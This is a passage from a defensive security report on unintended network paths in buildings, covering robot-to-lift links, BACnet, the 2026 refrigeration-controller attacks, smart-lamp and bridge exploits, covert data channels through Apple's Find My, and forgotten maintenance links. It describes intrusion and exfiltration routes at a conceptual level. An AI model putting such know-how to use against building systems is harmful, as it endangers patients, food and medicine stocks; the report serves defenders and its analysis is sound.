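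Once the robot is inside, Open-RMF sends the lift to level 5 over the same chain and then ends the session, which gives the lift back to people. The session label stops two robots from claiming one lift, but it doesn't prove who sent a request. Open-RMF's messages travel over ROS 2, a widely used set of robot software whose login and encryption features are off until an installer turns them on. Until then, another program on the same network could also send lift requests.

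The risk depends mostly on step 4. In a careful installation, the adapter is the only machine connected to both sides, and it passes on only lift requests. Someone who took over the fleet server could then hold a lift at the wrong floor, which is serious when a patient is waiting for surgery, but could not reach the lift controller's own settings. A less careful installer might connect the whole server network to the whole building control network to get the lift working sooner. The network plan could show the same line between "robots" and "lifts" in both cases. Researchers found flaws in the server for Aethon's TUG hospital robots that could have let an intruder interfere with lifts and doors, which suggests that the risk is real.

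Doors work much the same way. Open-RMF sends a door adapter a request to open a named door, then releases the door when no robot needs it. Fire alarms allow a safer arrangement because the robots only have to receive a signal. The fire panel can close an electrical contact when the alarm sounds, and a computer on the robots' side can read that contact. Open-RMF then sends the robots to park out of the way. The contact carries only the alarm signal, and only toward the robots' side, so a hijacked robot can't use it to silence the alarm.

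### Why BACnet controllers trust their neighbours

If a robot's server can reach the building control network, what it can do there depends on which devices the controllers accept commands from. Many controllers use BACnet, which ASHRAE, the American heating and cooling engineers' society, first published in 1995 so that equipment from different makers could work together. The original BACnet lets any device on the network send commands. On the dedicated networks that Holmberg described, anyone able to send a message had usually already got into the plant room.

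A BACnet controller holds a list of values, such as a room's current temperature, its target temperature and the speed of a fan. Any device on the network can find the controllers, read their values and change the adjustable ones. Each message contains the sender's address but no proof that the address is genuine. BACnet ranks competing instructions on sixteen priority levels so that a fire routine can override a timetable, but the sender chooses the level, and an intruder can choose a high one.

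BACnet also has its own ways of carrying messages around a building. Small controllers often share a cheap serial cable, which a BACnet router joins to the main network. Devices find each other by broadcasting messages, which ordinary network equipment stops at the edge of each segment. Installers therefore add broadcast management devices, which wrap a broadcast in a normal message, send it to another segment and rebroadcast it there. A computer elsewhere, such as an engineer's laptop, can register with one of these devices and take part as though it were on site.

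These relays can undo segmentation. Suppose a hospital puts the controls of its east and west wings on separate VLANs and allows one connection between them, linking two broadcast management devices. The firewall passes their traffic because it comes from known machines and is permitted, but the link lets a device in the east wing discover every controller in the west wing. Whether that device can also change the controllers' settings depends on what other traffic the firewall allows. The robot's phone in the earlier window-cleaning example had the same effect, but here an engineer installed the relay on purpose.

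ASHRAE added a secured version, BACnet Secure Connect (BACnet/SC), in 2019. Each device holds a digital certificate issued for that installation and encrypts its messages with the same technology that secure websites use. Each device opens a connection to a central hub, and the two check each other's certificates. The hub then passes on messages, including broadcasts, so the building no longer needs broadcast management devices. A visitor's laptop plugged into a spare socket cannot read the traffic or join in.

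A certificate proves only that a device belongs to the installation. Unless the maker or installer adds further limits, one certified device can still change another's settings, and a certified robot server would remain trusted after an intruder had taken it over. Most buildings also have old controllers that can't use BACnet/SC. An owner can put a router between them and the new hub, but the controllers behind that router will still trust each other. Someone also has to issue the certificates and renew them before they expire, which the estates department may never have done. An adapter limited to lift requests is probably better than making the robot's server a full member of the BACnet network, even the secured one.

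### How exposed the systems are

DIVD, the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, looks for insecure devices on the internet and warns the people responsible. In December 2021, during the response to a flaw in the Log4j software, its researchers found BACnet devices that were open to the internet. According to DIVD's *Exposed BACnet devices* (2022), they scanned for more on 5 January 2022, sent warnings in February and April, and notified government security teams. DIVD advised owners to restrict access or move to BACnet/SC. The case record shows that some owners had exposed a protocol without passwords to the internet, but it doesn't give the number of devices, so it can't be used to estimate the scale of the problem.

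The most quoted figures come from *State of CPS Security 2025* (2025) by Claroty, which sells security products for this sort of equipment ("CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems). Claroty analysed more than 467,000 devices in 529 organisations and found that 75% of the organisations had building management devices with known exploited vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that attackers have already used somewhere. Press accounts add that 51% had devices that were insecurely connected to the internet and also had flaws linked to ransomware.

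Both percentages are shares of organisations, but press accounts often report them as shares of devices. The study covered about 880 devices per organisation on average, and one flawed device was enough to put an organisation among the 75%. If each of those roughly 397 organisations had only one, fewer than one in a thousand of the devices studied would have been flawed. The real share is surely higher, but nobody can work it out from the 75%. The sample may also lean towards organisations that buy security products, which could push the figures either way because such buyers may take more care or may have more equipment to protect.

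### The refrigeration attacks of October 2026

On the night of 11 October 2026, attackers changed the settings of refrigeration controllers in hundreds of French supermarkets. The usual total of about 700 comes from *Une faille de sécurité dans des réfrigérateurs*, an article on the French site Developpez. *Cyberattaque contre des frigos connectés de supermarchés* (Barbarit, 2026) listed at least 300 Intermarché and Netto shops, 80 Carrefour, 80 U, about 30 Monoprix and several E. Leclerc. Those counts add up to at least 490 or so without the Leclerc shops, so 700 may be right, but "several hundred" is safer.

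The attackers made the freezers heat themselves. A commercial freezer has a defrost function that regularly melts the ice off its cooling coils, and running it for hours ruins the food. Some systems reportedly reached 50 °C. According to *French Supermarket Cyber-Attack Impacts More Refrigeration Controllers* (Poireault, 2026), the attackers changed a freezer's setting from −22 °C to 150 °C at a shop near Bordeaux, where a technician saw several settings change every second. The speed of the changes suggests that the attackers used a script. Chains had to destroy large amounts of fresh food, and the Developpez article puts the cost at several million euros. *Frostbitten in France* (Ellzey, 2026), an analysis for the internet-scanning company Censys, also reports fires in some cases.

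Investigators first identified two series of controllers from the Danish manufacturer Danfoss, AK-SM and AK-SC. These controllers monitor the temperatures in a shop, manage defrosting and let technicians adjust the equipment remotely. A Leclerc shop in the Tarn, in south-western France, also lost its refrigeration, but it used equipment from Dixell, a brand of the American company Copeland. Poireault reported that by 14 October the French government's alert also listed the Dixell and Copeland XWEB systems.

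#### How the controllers came to be reachable

European food law requires shops to keep timed temperature records for their fridges and to have an alarm for abnormal rises, which gives them a reason to connect the fridges to a network. Neither duty requires a login page that anyone on the internet can open, because a controller can send its readings out and an alarm can call a technician's phone. Inbound access existed mainly for maintenance.

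Doriane (2026), in *Refrigeration as Critical Infrastructure*, an analysis for the French scanning company ONYPHE, explains how shops' refrigeration controllers probably became reachable from the internet. Outside contractors install and maintain the controllers, often with little involvement from the retailer's IT department. A contractor who wants to adjust a freezer without driving to the shop needs remote access. The proper method is a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection that admits only authorised users, but somebody has to set it up and maintain it. Adding a rule to the shop's internet router that forwards outside visitors to the controller's web page is easier.

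The scan results fit this explanation. Most of the exposed pages were on the networks of ordinary telephone and broadband companies, where one would expect to find a shop's router. More than half used non-standard port numbers (a port number identifies which service on a computer a message is for), which suggests that individual technicians set them up by hand. Scanning companies find pages on unusual ports too, though some technicians may have believed the number would hide them. Many of the pages also lacked encryption, so a technician's password could cross the internet in readable form.

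ONYPHE counted 6,212 addresses in 95 countries in less than a week, nearly half of them in France. The number of controllers is uncertain because several can share one address, and one address can show several pages. Claroty had reported 2,765 exposed devices in August using Censys data. *Supermarket refrigeration cyberattacks*, by the security company Bitsight, warns that such counts are inflated, partly by honeypots (decoys that researchers put online to attract attackers), but even the lowest count left attackers many shops to target.

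#### What ANSSI concluded

Vincent Strubel, director general of France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, presented the agency's first conclusions to a Senate committee ten days after the attack. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Frigos de supermarchés piratés*, he said the attackers had used no advanced technique. They could reach the controllers directly from the internet, with no firewall or segmentation, and only weak passwords protected the administration pages. ANSSI has advised owners since 2014, in its guide to industrial systems, never to expose such equipment this way, but it has no power to make supermarkets follow that advice.

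Other accounts blamed flaws in the software. In August 2026, Claroty had published three such flaws in a newer Danfoss controller, including one that let an outsider bypass the login. Cooling Post, a trade publication, reports that Danfoss had already released an update that fixed them and had advised customers to keep the management pages off the internet. According to the Developpez article, the attack happened because owners had not installed updates. Strubel rejected the idea that the attackers had used recently published flaws. ANSSI's account deserves more weight because the agency was closer to the evidence than anyone else who has spoken publicly. If it is right, a fully updated controller with a weak password would still have been open to the attackers. The Paris prosecutor's investigation may add detail.

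Barbarit reports that security specialists had noticed the weakness several years earlier while auditing companies. Strubel also warned the senators that the health sector uses the same type of equipment to store vaccines and dangerous substances (David, 2026, *« Des défauts de sécurisation élémentaire et des mots de passe faibles »*).

The attackers came in from the internet, and no robot or AI system was involved. But the controllers would have accepted the same instructions from any machine that could open the web page and supply the password. BACnet/SC would not have helped, because it secures messages between controllers, and the attackers logged in to the web page.

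In *Incident de sécurité ciblant les Danfoss série AK-SM et AK-SC* (2026), an alert published on 12 October, ANSSI's emergency team, CERT-FR, advised owners to disconnect the controllers or restrict who could reach them. Owners who suspected an intrusion were to let only their contractors connect, reset the controller to its factory state, install all updates, replace the passwords and other secrets, check which user accounts existed and then configure the controller again. Restricting access first is sensible because a reset controller that is still open to everyone could be compromised again before the technician has finished.

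#### The second wave and the blood service

Attackers struck again early on 2 November. In *European Refrigerator Controller Redux*, a Censys report from the same day, Austin (2026) counted at least seven major supermarket chains among the victims, along with butchers and small grocers, in Belgium, Estonia, Ireland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden. This time the attackers compromised XWEB systems, which the French alert had named nearly three weeks earlier. That alert may have reached few grocers in countries such as Estonia.

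The same night, attackers changed the settings of cold rooms at three sites of the French blood service, the EFS. The rooms held plasma for transfusion and for making medicines. A Dutch rental company, Coolworld, maintained the refrigeration controls. Poireault (2026), in *France Blood Service Hack Sends Blood Storage Temperatures to 110°C*, cites a French newspaper's report that some rooms rose from −30 °C to 110 °C. EFS (2026) states only that the controllers' temperature and defrost thresholds had been set very high, and does not specify how warm the rooms became. They probably did not reach 110 °C, since plasma would not have survived that temperature and the EFS lost none.

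The EFS says its monitoring and alarm systems caught the change quickly. An on-call technician noticed the rising temperature, and staff either brought the equipment back under control or shut it down and moved the plasma elsewhere. Coolworld said the weakness was in another company's component, which Coolworld did not directly control. The blood service was at least two companies removed from the failed part, so it could hardly have found the flaw by inspecting its own network. An alarm that works independently of the refrigeration controller can detect a temperature change even if nobody knows about the flaw beforehand.

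On 5 November, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and three other federal departments published a fact sheet for owners of refrigeration systems. It mentions "three foreign blood service facilities" (quoted in Marsden, 2026, *FBI issues warning as hackers target grocery store refrigerators*). The agencies also warned that attackers could stop staff from seeing the current temperatures (The Hacker News, 2026, *U.S. Agencies Warn Refrigeration Controller Attacks Could Cause Fires and Inventory Losses*). If a hospital pharmacy relies on one controller to cool its vaccines and raise the alarm, an attack could disable both functions at once.

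The fact sheet lists login bypasses, the injection of hostile code and weak configurations among the likely methods. This doesn't necessarily contradict ANSSI, because the US agencies were describing what attackers may do, while Strubel was describing what they had done in October. *CISA, FBI Urge Action to Protect Industrial Refrigeration Networks* (Coker, 2026) reports the agencies' advice that owners should take controllers off the internet, put any remote access they need behind a firewall and separate the controllers from business networks. The agencies also advise owners to change default passwords, let only authorised devices make changes and replace equipment that its maker no longer supports.

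Between 9 October and 5 November, the number of exposed Danfoss pages in Censys's data fell from 3,004 to 708 and exposed XWEB systems fell from 3,708 to 2,420, a combined drop of 53%. Censys thinks suppliers acted or owners disconnected their equipment, though a controller behind a new firewall looks the same in a scan as one that an attacker has broken. More than 3,000 pages and systems remained visible after two well-publicised attacks. Nobody has publicly identified the attackers.

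### Whether a building controller leads anywhere else

Security companies often describe building controllers as a way into the rest of a network. Claroty writes that most attackers can use an insecure connection as "an initial foothold on the network". DIVD warns more cautiously that attackers could use a BACnet controller as a "pivot point" to spread from. It advises owners to prevent controllers from contacting office machines.

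The claim is technically sound. A modern controller is a small computer, and an intruder who can run programs on it can use its network connection. Access to the settings page lets an intruder change a freezer's temperature, but does not by itself let them run programs. However, one of the three Danfoss flaws let a person who had logged in run code on the controller. An attacker who guessed the password to a controller that lacked the update could therefore have done both. If the shop's network was not segmented, the attacker might then have been able to reach the tills and office computers.

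No public account shows that this happened. In the supermarkets, the reported damage was to refrigeration equipment and food. At the blood service, Poireault found no sign that the attack had affected any IT systems. In both cases, attackers reached the plant and damaged what it controlled.

Amir Preminger, Claroty's chief technology officer, told Poireault about a 2025 case in Israel in which an attacker already inside a food-processing site's network manipulated a refrigeration compressor and made it defrost. The attacker did not go on from the compressor to other systems. The 2013 breach of the American retailer Target is the usual example of intruders moving from building equipment into other systems, but they got in with a refrigeration contractor's stolen login, not through a refrigeration controller.

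The public evidence that attackers can damage a building's equipment is much stronger than the evidence that they use it to reach other systems. However, the public record is biased towards attacks that people notice. Staff would soon notice a freezer at 50 °C, but an intruder who used a heating controller to copy patient records would leave the heating alone. The lack of public cases is therefore only weak evidence that onward movement is rare, and following DIVD's advice to stop controllers from contacting office machines is a small burden compared with the harm an intruder could do by reaching them.

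The Israeli case is the closer parallel for a hospital that is about to connect delivery robots to its lifts. An intruder on the robots' server would already be inside the building's network, so a firewall at the hospital's internet connection would not stop them from reaching the lift controls, or the pharmacy's refrigerators if those share a network with the lifts.

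## Gateways and neighbouring wireless networks

A hospital can keep its lifts, refrigerators and robots on separate cables and VLANs and still have them joined by radio. The thermometer in a vaccine refrigerator and the tags that help porters find wheelchairs may run on batteries. Wi-Fi would drain those batteries quickly, so such devices often use low-power radio standards like Zigbee, Thread or Bluetooth. Few have their own internet connection. Their messages reach the building's network through a gateway, a device that joins two networks, often with different radio or data standards.

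### What a gateway passes on

A Zigbee device has a short address that works only inside its own radio network. According to *Zigbee vs. Matter over Thread* (2026), a single coordinator sets up that network, hands out its encryption keys and links it to other networks. In Philips Hue smart lighting, a small box called the bridge does this job. *Don't be silly* (Itkin, 2020) describes the bridge as the only device on both the lamps' network and the building's ordinary one. When someone dims a lamp from an app, the phone sends a normal network message to the bridge, which translates it into a Zigbee message.

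A bridge that is working properly passes on only lighting messages, so a lamp can't use it to contact a patient monitor. But the bridge, like a building controller, is a small computer, and a flaw that lets someone on the radio side run programs on it also gives that person its access to the building's network. The IT department may not know how many devices could exploit such a flaw, because a network scan finds the bridge but not the forty lamps behind it.

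Thread devices have their own IP addresses, and their gateway, called a border router, forwards messages without translating them. How far those messages can travel depends on the settings of the border router and the network behind it. Some smart speakers and television boxes contain a border router, so a resident could bring one into a care home without the manager knowing. A Thread network can have several border routers, and if one fails, traffic switches to another. This makes the network more reliable, but anyone who wants to cut the connection has to find all of them.

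### From lamp to lamp, and from lamp to office network

*IoT Goes Nuclear* (Ronen, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2016) showed that Philips Hue smart lamps could infect one another. The lamps were supposed to accept a new controller only at very close range, but a bug let the researchers bypass that check. The researchers also worked out the single secret key that protected the lamps' software updates, using equipment that cost a few hundred dollars. With the bug and the key, they could take a lamp away from its owner's network and replace its software.

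Researchers tested a wireless takeover of lamps from a moving car and made lamps in a university building flicker from more than 70 metres away. They then flew a drone towards an office building where they had installed several lamps on one floor. Some lamps responded soon after take-off, when the drone was about 350 metres away, and more responded as it came closer.

The best-known claim in the study is that an infection could spread through every smart lamp in a city. This was a calculation. The researchers estimated that in Paris, with an area of about 105 square kilometres, an infection would die out if there were fewer than about 15,000 randomly placed lamps and would spread everywhere if there were more. The threshold comes from percolation theory, the mathematics of how scattered points link up. Points scattered at random on a surface join into one huge cluster once each has about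 4.5 others within range, on average. If a lamp's radio reaches 100 metres, it covers 0.0314 square kilometres, and the Paris figure follows:

15,000 lamps ÷ 105 km² × 0.0314 km² ≈ 4.5 lamps in range

The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of the risk inside a building. If walls cut the range to 10 metres, one lamp for every 70 square metres would be enough, and an office with smart lighting throughout has many more than that. This estimate assumes that every lamp has the same flaw, which is more likely in one building, where a single contractor fitted them all, than across Paris.

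Ronen and colleagues wrote that Philips had confirmed and fixed the takeover flaw. Itkin, a researcher at the security company Check Point who continued their work, says that the update stopped an ordinary lamp from capturing its neighbours, which would prevent a chain reaction, but that someone with their own transmitter could still capture a lamp and change its software. His account is more convincing because he later used the remaining flaw himself. The wider Zigbee standard was also slow to change. *Exploring Security Economics in IoT Standardization Efforts* (2018) found that Zigbee 3.0, released in 2016, had kept a joining procedure for lamps without replacing its leaked key.

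Itkin investigated whether an attacker could use a compromised smart lamp to reach the network behind its bridge. The first flaw he found was absent from newer bridge software, and he could not exploit the second, but the third let him take over the bridge from a lamp he controlled. Check Point's *The Dark Side of Smart Lighting* describes the full attack, from the lamp through the bridge to a computer on the same network. Morris (2020) reported that an attacker could start from more than 100 metres away with a laptop and an antenna.

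The route depended on two things the attacker did not directly control. Someone had to add the captured lamp to the bridge, as people do when a lamp seems faulty, and the target computer had to lack a fix for a well-known Windows flaw. An up-to-date computer would have blocked the last step, but the intruder would still have controlled a machine inside the building. Check Point was advertising a product for protecting such devices, but Signify, which owns the Hue brand, confirmed the flaw in its product. Check Point reported that flaw in November 2019, and Signify released an automatic update before the full details were published.

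The update fixed that flaw, but the bridge had others. Two teams broke into the Hue bridge on the second day of a hacking contest in October 2025, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Ireland 2025* (2025). One of them, from the French company Synacktiv, won $20,000 for a flaw that nobody had yet shown there. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Philips Hue Bridge Zigbee Stack Custom Command Handler Heap-based Buffer Overflow* (2026), an advisory that credits the team's members, appears to describe the same flaw. The flaw in the advisory closely resembles the 2020 one. Data arriving over Zigbee overfills a space in the bridge's memory, and the attack works only if a user has started to add a device. The advisory names the software version in which Signify fixed the flaw. It doesn't cover what an intruder could reach from the bridge, which would depend on the building. Putting the bridge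 in its own network segment, with access only to the maker's update service and the phones that control the lights, also limits the damage from future flaws of this kind.

### What Thread and Matter change

Many newer connected devices use Matter, a standard that runs over Thread and Wi-Fi. The Connectivity Standards Alliance, a group of hundreds of companies, created it so that products from different makers would work together. *ThreadFuzzer* (2025) credits Matter with much of Thread's growth.

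Matter requires end-to-end encryption and a check that each new device is a genuine certified product, a clear improvement on lamps that share one leaked key. The encryption lets a border router forward Matter messages without being able to read them, so an intruder who takes over the border router learns less than one who takes over a Zigbee bridge. It also prevents the building's firewall from reading the messages.

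Matter devices belong to a group called a fabric, whose members can recognise and control one another. *From Temporary Access to Persistent Surveillance* (October 2026) reports seven flaws, three in Matter's design and four in its reference software. Someone with brief physical access to a home could use them to add a hidden device to the fabric, then watch and control the whole fabric while everything seemed to work normally. The study concerns private homes, where few strangers are ever alone with the equipment. Such access may be easier to get in a care home, which has visitors every afternoon.

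A fabric can include devices on both Thread and Wi-Fi, so a hidden device with only a low-power radio might be able to control a door lock on the Wi-Fi. But the demonstrated control covers only devices in the fabric and does not show that an intruder could reach office computers on the same network. Evidence for routes to such computers still comes mainly from Zigbee.

*Things that Matter* (2026) lists several earlier studies that also found ways around Matter's protections. One describes how devices could gain permissions that the owner had not approved, and another found vulnerabilities using tests generated by a large language model. Public testing of Thread itself began more recently. ThreadFuzzer, a tool that tests Thread software with malformed messages, dates from November 2025, so a short list of known flaws is weak evidence that the software is sound.

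### Through a neighbour's Wi-Fi

The strongest evidence that intruders use nearby wireless networks comes from a break-in at an unnamed organisation in Washington, D.C., which the security company Volexity investigated in 2022. TechTarget's *Volexity details Russia's novel 'Nearest Neighbor Attack'* (2024) summarises Volexity's report. Volexity blamed a Russian state group often called Fancy Bear, which was looking for information about Ukraine.

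The intruders had obtained the passwords of three employees at the target organisation. These were not enough to log in to its internet-facing services, which required a second proof of identity. The staff Wi-Fi required only a password, but the intruders were thousands of miles out of range. They broke into organisations in nearby buildings until they found a computer with both a cable connection and a Wi-Fi adapter. They controlled it over the internet and used its adapter to join the target's Wi-Fi. TechSpot reports that the chain ran through as many as three networks.

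The computer next door was acting as a gateway, although nobody had set it up as one. It would not have been listed in the victim's inventory, and the neighbour had no reason to record a laptop's Wi-Fi adapter as a connection to another company. A robot that uses a network cable at its charging dock and Wi-Fi elsewhere has the same two kinds of connection.

About a month after the intruders seemed to have gone, they came back through the guest Wi-Fi. The organisation believed this network was completely separate from its wired one, but a single machine was accessible from both. One account still had its old password.

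Volexity's account is hard to check because the victim is anonymous. Its attribution has some outside support, since the intruders used a tool that Microsoft separately linked to the same group. Volexity advised organisations to protect Wi-Fi as carefully as other remote access and to separate it from wired networks. Requiring a second proof of identity to join the Wi-Fi would have stopped the original entry.

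### Shared neighbourhood networks and passing phones

Some companies sell products that relay data through other people's equipment. Amazon Sidewalk uses Echo speakers and other Amazon devices as gateways, called Sidewalk Bridges, which share a small part of their owners' internet connection with compatible devices nearby. Route Fifty's *Amazon Sidewalk promises secure, wide-ranging IoT network* (2023) reported that Amazon had opened the network to outside developers and that participation was on by default. Amazon gives a range of up to a kilometre or half a mile and says that more than 90% of people in the US live within coverage.

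An office in a covered area could therefore contain a sensor that reaches the internet through a speaker in the flat across the road. The sensor's traffic would never pass through the office's firewall. ITPro's *Amazon devices to start communicating with each other by default* gives the limits at launch as 80 kilobits per second and 500 megabytes a month for each account. A device sending at full speed would use up the monthly allowance in about 14 hours. Sidewalk encrypts its traffic in several layers, which protects the sensor's data from the neighbour but doesn't help the office find the sensor. This path follows from how Sidewalk works, and published concern has mostly been about privacy, not break-ins.

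Phone-finding networks carry far less data. A lost tag on Apple's Find My network broadcasts a short identifier over Bluetooth. A passing Apple device picks it up, adds its own location in encrypted form and uploads the result once it has an internet connection. *Symbolic verification of Apple's Find My location-tracking protocol* (2025) notes that Find My comes installed on almost all Apple products. *Snatcher* (2026) found that devices enter the lost state a short distance from their owner and soon after losing their Bluetooth connection.

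Positive Security's *Send My* (2021) showed that a device could hide a message in those identifiers. The sender, a cheap processor with Bluetooth and no internet connection, transmitted about three bytes a second, and each part of the message usually took between one minute and an hour to arrive. *TagAlong* (Bellon, Yen and Pannuto, 2023) raised the rate to as much as 12.5 bytes a second, with up to 97% of the data arriving. SC Media describes a later test by Positive Security in which a modified keyboard sent out what people typed on it.

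These channels only carry data outwards, so nobody could use them to steer a robot. They are also difficult for Apple to close. To protect privacy, Apple designed Find My so that its servers can't link an identifier to a tag's owner, which also prevents them from distinguishing a real tag from a disguised message. Positive Security thought Apple could make misuse harder but probably not prevent it. A building's owner has more control over the robot, which would need software written for the purpose and couldn't use this path with its Bluetooth switched off.

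The Unitree G1 sends a 4.5-kilobyte condition report every five minutes, or about 40 megabytes a month, which would fit easily within Sidewalk's launch limits. At the fastest rate in *TagAlong*, one report would take six minutes to send, so the robot would fall further behind with each one, but a stolen password would take only a second or two.

### What a moving robot adds

A delivery robot passes hundreds of radios as it moves around, while a camera on a wall stays near the same ones. If the robot's Bluetooth radio reaches 10 metres, it covers about 314 square metres when the robot is standing still. As the robot travels along a straight 200-metre corridor, the radio covers about 4,300 square metres, nearly 14 times as much. Walls would reduce both areas, and some of the space covered might belong to the tenant next door.

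At one metre per second, the robot is within range of a given device for at most 20 seconds, long enough to send 250 bytes at the *TagAlong* rate. It has much longer when it waits for a lift or charges overnight.

A robot's movement can also create paths that a diagram of the building at any single moment would miss. A robot could collect data from a sensor in the basement, where the robot has no signal, and pass it on upstairs an hour later, without the basement and the upstairs network ever being in contact. If the robot visits the basement last, it can't deliver the data upstairs until its next round.

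Phones can carry messages out of a shielded space. In one test, Bellon and colleagues put a transmitter and an iPhone in a box that blocked radio signals, sent 1,000 messages, and then took the phone out so that it could upload them. Shielding a room therefore does not close the path if people carry phones in and out. In the drone and car tests with smart lamps, moving a single transmitter let it control lamps that it would not have reached from where it started. In the closest demonstration with robots, a Unitree G1 compromised a second G1 in the same room.

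These separate results show that the parts work, but it is still an inference that a hospital robot could link networks in this way during its normal rounds. The robot would need a suitable radio, software that uses it, and devices along its route that respond. Most delivery robots probably lack at least the software.

A robot's mobility can also help defenders. *RogueRover* (2026) describes a patrolling robot that tracks down unauthorised Wi-Fi access points without relying on sensors already installed in the building. The evaluation was limited to stationary devices on one floor, and the paper does not address an intruder who switches off the transmitter when the robot approaches.

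### Whether short range makes these paths safe

Most building owners reasonably worry more about attacks from the internet than about someone in the car park. The published limits seem to support this view, at least for low-power radios.

| Path | Published range | Published data limit | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zigbee lamps | More than 70 metres from a car, about 350 from a drone | 127 bytes in each radio message | Both ways |
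| Neighbour's Wi-Fi | Nearby buildings | No special limit | Both ways |
| Amazon Sidewalk | Up to a kilometre or half a mile | 80 kilobits per second and 500 megabytes a month at launch | Both ways |
| Apple's Find My | Bluetooth range of a passing Apple device | 3 to 12.5 bytes per second in the two main tests | Outwards only |

Wireless range limits the length of each step in a path, but a path can have many steps. In the Washington case, only the last step was short. TechSpot reports that in 2018 officials in The Hague caught Russian spies with Wi-Fi equipment in the boot of a car outside the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. By 2022, Fancy Bear could get the same kind of access without sending anyone. With a gateway, the short step is the one to the bridge, and an intruder who takes over the bridge can then reach whatever it can reach. Limits on message size don't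 offer much protection either, since Itkin took over the Hue bridge within Zigbee's 127-byte limit.

Short range still limits the number of people who can attack, and the effort deters many of them. The Washington intruders belonged to a state group with a particular target, and skilled researchers carried out the lamp attacks. The supermarket attackers needed only weak passwords and a login page that was open to the internet. A care home with a limited budget should close any such page before it works on securing its lamps. An embassy, or a hospital treating a head of state, has more reason to consider attacks through a neighbouring building.

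## Maintenance and remote-support links

A lift contractor in another city can usually connect to a building without coming within radio range, because the building's managers have agreed to a remote link. Most maintenance links start as intended paths. They become unintended when they reach further than anyone planned, or when they remain in place after the work they were for has ended.

### Why makers and contractors keep a way in

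Suppose a hospital delivery robot stops outside a ward at two in the morning. An engineer who can connect from home and read its error log might have it moving again in ten minutes. Without that connection, the robot blocks the corridor until somebody drives over, and nurses carry the medicines themselves.

Makers also have reasons to want remote links. A company that repairs machines under warranty saves a visit if it can diagnose the fault first and send the right part. It can also update every machine it has sold without waiting for each owner to act. Few people know how to repair any one model of robot, and a remote link lets one of them look after dozens of sites. Tal Laufer of Claroty says organisations have relied more on remote access since the pandemic began, to manage staff and outside suppliers more efficiently. Claroty sells a remote-access product, but the explanation is plausible.

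### The forms these links take

The SANS Institute, which sells security training, lists manufacturers' portals, diagnostic tools, engineers' laptops and mobile modems among the ways into industrial equipment, and buildings have much the same entry points.

| Form | Who usually controls it | How it outlives its purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Remote-desktop tool, which lets someone elsewhere see and use a computer's screen | The contractor who installed it | The contractor adds it for one repair and nobody uninstalls it |
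| Permanent tunnel, an encrypted connection that a device opens to an outside server and keeps open | The device's maker | It restarts with the device, even after the maker stops selling that model |
| Mobile router fitted beside the equipment | The contractor, who pays for the SIM card | It works until someone cancels the SIM or unplugs the router |
| Cloud portal, a website for monitoring or adjusting equipment | The maker, though the customer may manage some accounts | Accounts stay open after engineers change jobs |
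| Technician's laptop | The contractor | Saved passwords and settings stay on it after the contract ends |

A technician's laptop connects a lift controller's network to the internet if it is plugged into the controller while using a phone's internet connection. The connection ends when the technician leaves with the laptop, which makes the laptop look like the safest link but also means that a network scan the next morning won't find the connection.

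An IT department can remove a remote-desktop tool from a computer it manages, but it has no control over a contractor's SIM card and may not know which of a maker's employees can log in to the portal. Withdrawing access can also be slow. Tosi's *The Weakest Link in OT Security*, a press release from a company that sells secure remote access, reports that one in three US organisations took hours or longer to withdraw a supplier's access after a job.

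### How many links a site has

The most quoted count comes from Claroty (2024), which analysed data from more than 50,000 industrial devices with remote access. It found that 55% of the organisations had at least four remote-access tools and 33% had at least six. Dark Reading's *Remote Access Sprawl Strains Industrial OT Network Security* adds that some had as many as 16. Claroty also reported that 79% had more than two tools without features such as session recording or multi-factor authentication. In the same press release, Claroty advertises its own replacement for these tools.

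Dark Reading names sectors including drug makers, car makers, mining, and oil and gas, but not hospitals, care homes or offices. Claroty acknowledges that many of the tools may serve ordinary IT work, so the figures probably overstate the number of maintenance links. But a count of software tools could easily miss a router on a plant-room wall. A large hospital might well have as many links as a factory, but these figures don't show whether it does.

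*State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) surveyed 330 industrial security professionals and found that about 31% worked for organisations with no formal central list of remote-access points. This finding is probably useful to building managers, who have to know about a link before they can close it.

The survey, which had commercial sponsors, can't show what share of incidents started with maintenance links. Its best-known finding, that half of all incidents began with remote access, goes beyond the data. About 73 respondents (22%) reported an incident, and half of them ticked "unauthorized access (external actor)" as one of several possible types. That type would cover an intruder who got in through an infected email as well as one who used a contractor's link.

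### Target: a login for invoices

The thieves who stole card data from Target in 2013 got in with a refrigeration contractor's login, not through the cooling equipment. *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a report by the Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff, describes what the login was for and what the thieves did next.

The contractor, Fazio Mechanical Services of Pennsylvania, had remote access to Target's network to send bills, submit contracts and manage projects. The thieves reportedly stole its login with infected emails at least two months before the breach. They entered Target's network on 12 November, and by the end of the month most of the tills were running software that copied customers' card details. They took data on about 40 million cards and personal details of up to 70 million people.

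How the thieves got from the supplier's login to the tills is still unclear. A former member of Target's security team thought the login was for a billing system that Target had not fully isolated from the rest of its network. Outside analysts suggested the thieves then used a default account in some IT management software. The Senate staff relied on press reports and expert analyses, and Target had not finished its own investigation, so this part of the account is much less certain than the parts before and after it.

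Target had several chances to stop the theft. According to a former manager, the company rarely asked minor contractors for a second proof of identity. When the thieves installed programs to send the data out, Target's security software raised urgent alerts, but staff did not act on them. Two months before the theft, an assessor had certified that Target met the card industry's security standard.

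The unintended part of the route ran from the billing system to the tills. A network plan could have shown Fazio's connection to the billing system correctly without showing that part. A hospital that gives a robot maker a login for ordering spare parts should therefore check what the ordering system can reach, even if the login seems harmless.

### The Unitree Go1: back door or carelessness

Target knew that Fazio had a login, but the Go1, a robot dog that Unitree launched in 2021, came with a remote-access service that its documentation did not mention. *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), a disclosure from the security research group AHA!, describes the service as a commercial program called CloudSail, which started when the robot did and created a tunnel to it from outside.

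The robot opened this tunnel from inside the owner's network, as the DJI and Shark vacuums open their cloud links. Anyone with the management key could control the robot and use it to reach other machines on the same network. One key worked for every robot on the service. Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, who later found the Bluetooth flaw in Unitree's newer robots, confirmed this on each other's robot dogs.

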